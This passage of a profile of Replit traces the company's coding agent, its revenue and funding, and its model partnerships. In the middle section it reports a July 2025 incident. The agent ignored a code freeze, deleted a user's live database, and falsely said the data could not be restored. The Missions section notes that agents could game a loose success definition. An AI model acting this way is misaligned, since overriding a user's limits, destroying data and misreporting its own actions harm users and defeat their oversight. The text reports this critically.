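Replit released Replit Agent in September 2024, four months after the layoffs, and revenue began to rise sharply almost at once. The company's earlier tool, Ghostwriter, had suggested code to people who were already programming. Replit Agent was a coding agent, a language model that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps without a person directing each one. A user could describe an application in ordinary English and get a working version at a web address.

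### From a request to a running application

SiliconANGLE's *Replit raises $250M at $3B valuation for its AI application builder* (2025) gives the example of a salesperson who might ask the agent for a tool that ranks sales leads by how likely they are to buy. The agent first makes a plan, which might include a form for entering leads, a way to score them and a sorted list, and then writes the code.

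A language model only produces text, so another program has to carry out its instructions. The model writes a command to create a file or install a package, and the program runs the command on Replit's server and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the application crashes, the program sends the error message back to the model, which edits the code and tries again.

Olostep, a software company, describes the early design in a blog post. A manager agent directed the work, editor agents wrote the code and a verifier agent checked it. The models gave commands in a small Python-like language that Replit designed, and about 90% were valid. On a job with 50 commands, around five would fail, so the agent had to notice failures and recover from them.

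The salesperson's leads have to be there the next day, so the application needs a database. The agent creates a table with a command something like this:

```
CREATE TABLE leads (name TEXT, company TEXT, score INTEGER);
```

Replit runs the database itself, using technology from the company Neon, and has a separate store for files such as videos, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026).

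Agent 3, released in September 2025, could test an application by opening it in a browser and clicking through it as a person would. For example, it might enter an invented lead, save it and check that it appeared in the list. Replit (2025) said Agent 3 could work for up to 200 minutes at a time, compared with 20 for Agent 2 and two for the original. The company called it "ten times more autonomous" than earlier versions, which seems to refer to the increase from 20 minutes to 200. A longer run allows a bigger job, but the agent can also spend three hours making mistakes. SiliconANGLE reported that Agent 4 followed in March 2026 with more design tools and the ability to work on several tasks at once.

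The salesperson can then run a security scanner over the code and the packages it uses, and publish the application on Replit's servers.

Replit had built much of this before it had an agent. Its servers could already run, isolate and publish people's programs. A chatbot could have written the same code in 2024, but the salesperson would then have had to find somewhere to run it. The same problem had bothered Masad at university, and it mattered even more to people who could not program.

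The agent also put more strain on the servers, because it ran code that nobody had read. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein et al., 2026) describes how Replit rebuilt the system, which holds hundreds of millions of projects, around microVMs. These are small virtual computers that each have their own Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in a shared kernel may let one program reach another, but with separate kernels a malicious program has to break through another layer first.

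### Whether Replit invented the coding agent

Coding agents existed before September 2024, though Masad told Platformer that Replit "invented the coding agent" that month and that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and other products copied it. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition showed Devin, which planned a programming job, wrote and ran the code, and looked things up in a browser. A few weeks later, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, which fixed faults in existing software. Auto-GPT had put a language model in a similar loop in 2023, though it often got stuck.

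Claude Code came out in February 2025, after Replit Agent, but that does not show that Anthropic copied it. Masad said the makers of these products would admit it, but he gave no evidence.

He made a better claim in the 2025 funding announcement, that Replit was the first to make vibe coding a reality for people with no programming experience. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI, without reading the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, five months after Replit Agent came out. Devin was for engineering teams and few people could get it in 2024, while Replit offered its agent to ordinary paying subscribers. Anthropic's chatbot could already make small interactive programs in summer 2024, but it didn't supply a database or a server. Replit has a good case for being the first to offer ordinary subscribers a coding agent with both included.

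Masad dislikes the term "vibe coding". He told Platformer that people who hear the word "coding" assume they have to learn something complicated.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 the agent deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, a venture investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had been building an application with Replit for more than a week and posting about it on X.

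Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the application's database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway and recovered the data.

When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked". That reply is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

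The agent was able to delete the data because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, which made the agent less likely to change things but did not remove its access to the database. The development version of the application also used the same database as the public version, so a mistake in development destroyed the public version's data.

Software companies have long avoided this by keeping two databases. Programmers experiment on one that holds test data, so mistakes there don't affect customers, and the live one changes only when they deliberately release a new version. Masad wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and said his team had started introducing this separation automatically over the weekend. He also promised a mode in which users could discuss a plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

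The response was quick and sensible. But Replit was selling to people who could not be expected to know about test databases, so it should have separated test data from live data before giving an agent access to either.

### Revenue and investors

The incident did not noticeably slow sales. That September, Replit announced annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $150 million, up from $2.8 million less than a year earlier. The Information's *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents* (2025) has some of the best figures for the months in between, and cites a person close to the company for the July figure. Asplund's *Replit passes $500M/year* (2026) has the fullest figures for the period since, which are outside estimates.

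| Date | Annualised revenue | Roughly, per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $2 million | $0.2 million | The Information |
| February 2025 | over $32 million | $2.7 million | The Information |
| July 2025 | $144 million | $12 million | The Information |
| September 2025 | $150 million | $12.5 million | Replit |
| End of 2025 | $300 million | $25 million | Asplund |
| April 2026 | $525 million | $44 million | Asplund |

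Replit's announcement describes the $2.8 million as annualised revenue, while Platformer reports it as the company's total revenue for 2024. Both could be nearly right, because eight months at the pre-agent rate would have brought in around $1.5 million, and the agent could easily have added the rest by December.

Olostep gives $240 million as Replit's revenue for the whole of 2025, but that is inconsistent with the table. Even if Replit had earned $12 million in each of the first seven months, which it did not, its revenue for the year would have fallen well short of that figure. The $240 million is almost certainly another annualised figure, from the autumn.

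Much of this money went to the companies whose models Replit used. The Information reported that Replit's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, ranged from minus 14% to 36% during 2025. At minus 14%, Replit spent $1.14 to serve a customer who paid $1. Traditional software companies often keep about 80 cents of each dollar because another user costs them very little, while a coding agent costs money each time it does anything.

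Investors were willing to overlook this. Prysm Capital led a $250 million round, announced in September 2025, that valued Replit at $3 billion. In March 2026 a group including Databricks Ventures, Okta Ventures and the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal invested $400 million at a valuation of $9 billion. By then Replit had raised a total of $922 million, according to 20VC's *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing* (2026). Asplund calculates that the March valuation was 19 times annualised revenue. That is high for most businesses, but the 2023 valuation had been more than 400 times revenue. Replit's valuation had risen almost eightfold since then, and its revenue had grown much faster.

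Masad, whose family has Palestinian roots, has publicly criticised Israel over the war in Gaza. The war is a contentious subject among technology investors, so his views could have made it harder to raise money, but they did not drive away his main backers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Startup Replit Valued at $3 Billion With New Funding* (2025) lists Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among those who invested again, and Replit's announcement also lists Paul Graham.

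Replit aims to reach $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, or about $83 million that December. A memo to investors from the summer of 2025 had set the deadline at the end of 2027, and Masad brought it forward after Business Insider obtained the memo, according to Briefly's *Vibe coding startup Replit is projecting $1 billion in revenue*, a digest of Business Insider's report. On Asplund's estimates, revenue grew by about 15% a month in early 2026, and from April it had to grow by a little over 8% a month to meet the target. That looked achievable, and Platformer reported in mid-2026 that Replit said it was on track, but the April estimate is still the latest revenue figure.

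### Telling people not to learn to code

Masad had spent his career making programming easier to learn, first at Codecademy and then at Replit. In 2020 he still argued that people should learn some code, though they would need less and less of it. A podcast gave the name Amjad's Law to his idea that the return on learning to program kept doubling, because improving tools let people do more with a little knowledge.

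In 2025 Masad said that most people should not bother learning to code. He told Platformer that this was painful to admit after 15 years, but that an entrepreneur who isn't honest with himself will lose the company. He dated the change to the 2025 release of Anthropic's new Claude models, including Opus, and said he was already building software without reading the code before Karpathy named the practice "vibe coding". That order is doubtful, because Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4 came out in May.

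The advice suits Replit's business, though that doesn't make it wrong. Many engineers objected that beginners would publish insecure applications, and Masad answered that "any problem AI could create, AI could solve". The deleted database fits that view poorly, because an AI caused the problem and Replit's main remedy was to separate test data from live data, a precaution much older than language models.

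Masad said that Replit's engineers still read code when they are about to release it, though the company is automating more of that review. His advice makes much more sense for someone who wants a tool for their own work than for someone who will be responsible when a large system fails.

Masad is generally optimistic about AI, and in an interview that a16z republished in April 2026 he argued that it means empowerment rather than existential risk. He expects more jobs overall, spread across more companies, but is "100% sure" that individual companies will shrink and lay people off. He told Platformer that it was cruel to tell workers in their fifties to retrain, and that the government should be thinking about them.

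### The self-driving company

Masad has tried to run Replit on the same principles. He describes a chief executive as "a kind of glorified router", someone who spends much of the day passing information between people. He wants software to do most of that, and calls the result the "self-driving company".

Employees ask an internal bot questions about the business, and it searches the company's documents, database and code and writes a report. When someone reports a bug, a colleague can tag an AI engineer in Slack, and it prepares a fix for review. Employees have also built replacements for software that Replit used to buy. The company had three or four analytics products and has cancelled or cut back most of them. In July 2026 Masad said Replit had replaced a contract worth at least $1 million a year with an internal tool, but he didn't know which contract when Platformer asked.

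Replit says its engineers contributed 5.8 times as many lines of code in the first half of 2026, and that the amount each person shipped nearly tripled with no loss of quality. If both figures count the same thing, the number of people contributing roughly doubled. Neither figure measures how much more useful the product became. An agent can write 500 lines where a careful programmer would write 50, and somebody has to maintain them all. Masad conceded that more code is not always better, but said Replit needed many attempts to find its next successful product.

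Replit's use of agents in customer support is more modest, but useful. At a San Francisco conference covered in EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* (2026), Masad explained that agents collect the technical facts about a complaint, then an employee chooses the reply and decides whether to ask for a change to the code. He also expects Replit to employ more people in three years than it does now.

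### Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic

Replit depends on much larger companies to reach its customers and supply its models, and it has had public difficulties with two of them.

Masad told Platformer that Replit had "had some trouble" working with Apple but had good relations with Google and Microsoft. He didn't explain the trouble, but one obvious source of friction is that Apple reviews apps before people can install them, while Replit lets people create and run software that Apple hasn't reviewed.

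The other is Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran Replit's first agent. Masad has said that Replit was until recently one of Anthropic's five largest customers. But Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so Replit was paying a competitor for its most important component.

OpenAI offered a cheaper alternative on 30 July 2026, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80%. Three weeks later Replit made Luna the default for its paying subscribers under the name Free Mode, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*. Free Mode requires a subscription of $20 or $100 a month, but simple requests no longer use up the subscriber's allowance. If a task needs a stronger model, the agent switches to one and returns to Luna afterwards. Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) describes a similar system that weighs quality, speed and cost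 for each task.

This helps with an old complaint about unpredictable costs. Masad admitted to Platformer that users never know whether a request will cost $10, $20 or the whole month's credits, and said he had himself trained a small model to estimate the price in advance.

In mid-October 2026, Masad said on stage at TechCrunch Disrupt that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic and that OpenAI's Sol and Astra models were now better at building applications from scratch. TechCrunch reported the remark on 17 October, along with a denial from people who said the partnership was still in place. Masad clarified after the panel that users could still choose Claude, according to *Replit adota OpenAI como padrão e abandona Anthropic* (Rockweew, 2026), a Portuguese account of the TechCrunch report. He said OpenAI was now the "preferred partner" for the agent because of its performance, its price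 and the strength of the relationship.

The clarification is right, and the statement on stage was wrong, at least if taken literally. On 2 December the monitoring site outages.live relayed Replit's notice that its Anthropic models were running poorly and a fix was coming. Replit would have had no reason to fix models it had stopped offering. The change of default still matters to Anthropic because most users never pick a model themselves.

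### Missions

Masad told Platformer that within three years people would use fewer apps, because agents would solve problems directly or use apps on people's behalf. He acknowledged that this might hurt a company whose product makes apps. Replit's answer so far is Missions, which it launched on 17 November 2026. A customer gives a goal, a budget and some limits instead of describing an application, and many agents work towards the goal together.

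*Introducing Replit Missions* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for "our first 10 paying enterprise customers". The software first asks what counts as success, for example whether a paid trial is enough or only a signed annual contract. The agents then work out which industries and buyers to approach. The definition must be precise because the agents measure their own progress against it, and a loose one would let them count ten cheap trials as success.

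Replit's main evidence is DataCat, a system it had Missions build so that it could monitor its own applications instead of paying another company to do so. The name is apparently a joke about the monitoring company Datadog. In two days, within a budget of $3,000, the agents built dashboards, alerts and a tool for tracing requests through an application, then tested the system against targets for speed and reliability.

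That is very cheap if DataCat works well enough to rely on, since $3,000 would pay an American software engineer for only a few days. The test also suits agents, because they can check within seconds whether an alert fires and try again if it doesn't. Finding ten companies willing to sign a contract, by contrast, takes months, and agents cannot rerun a failed sales call.
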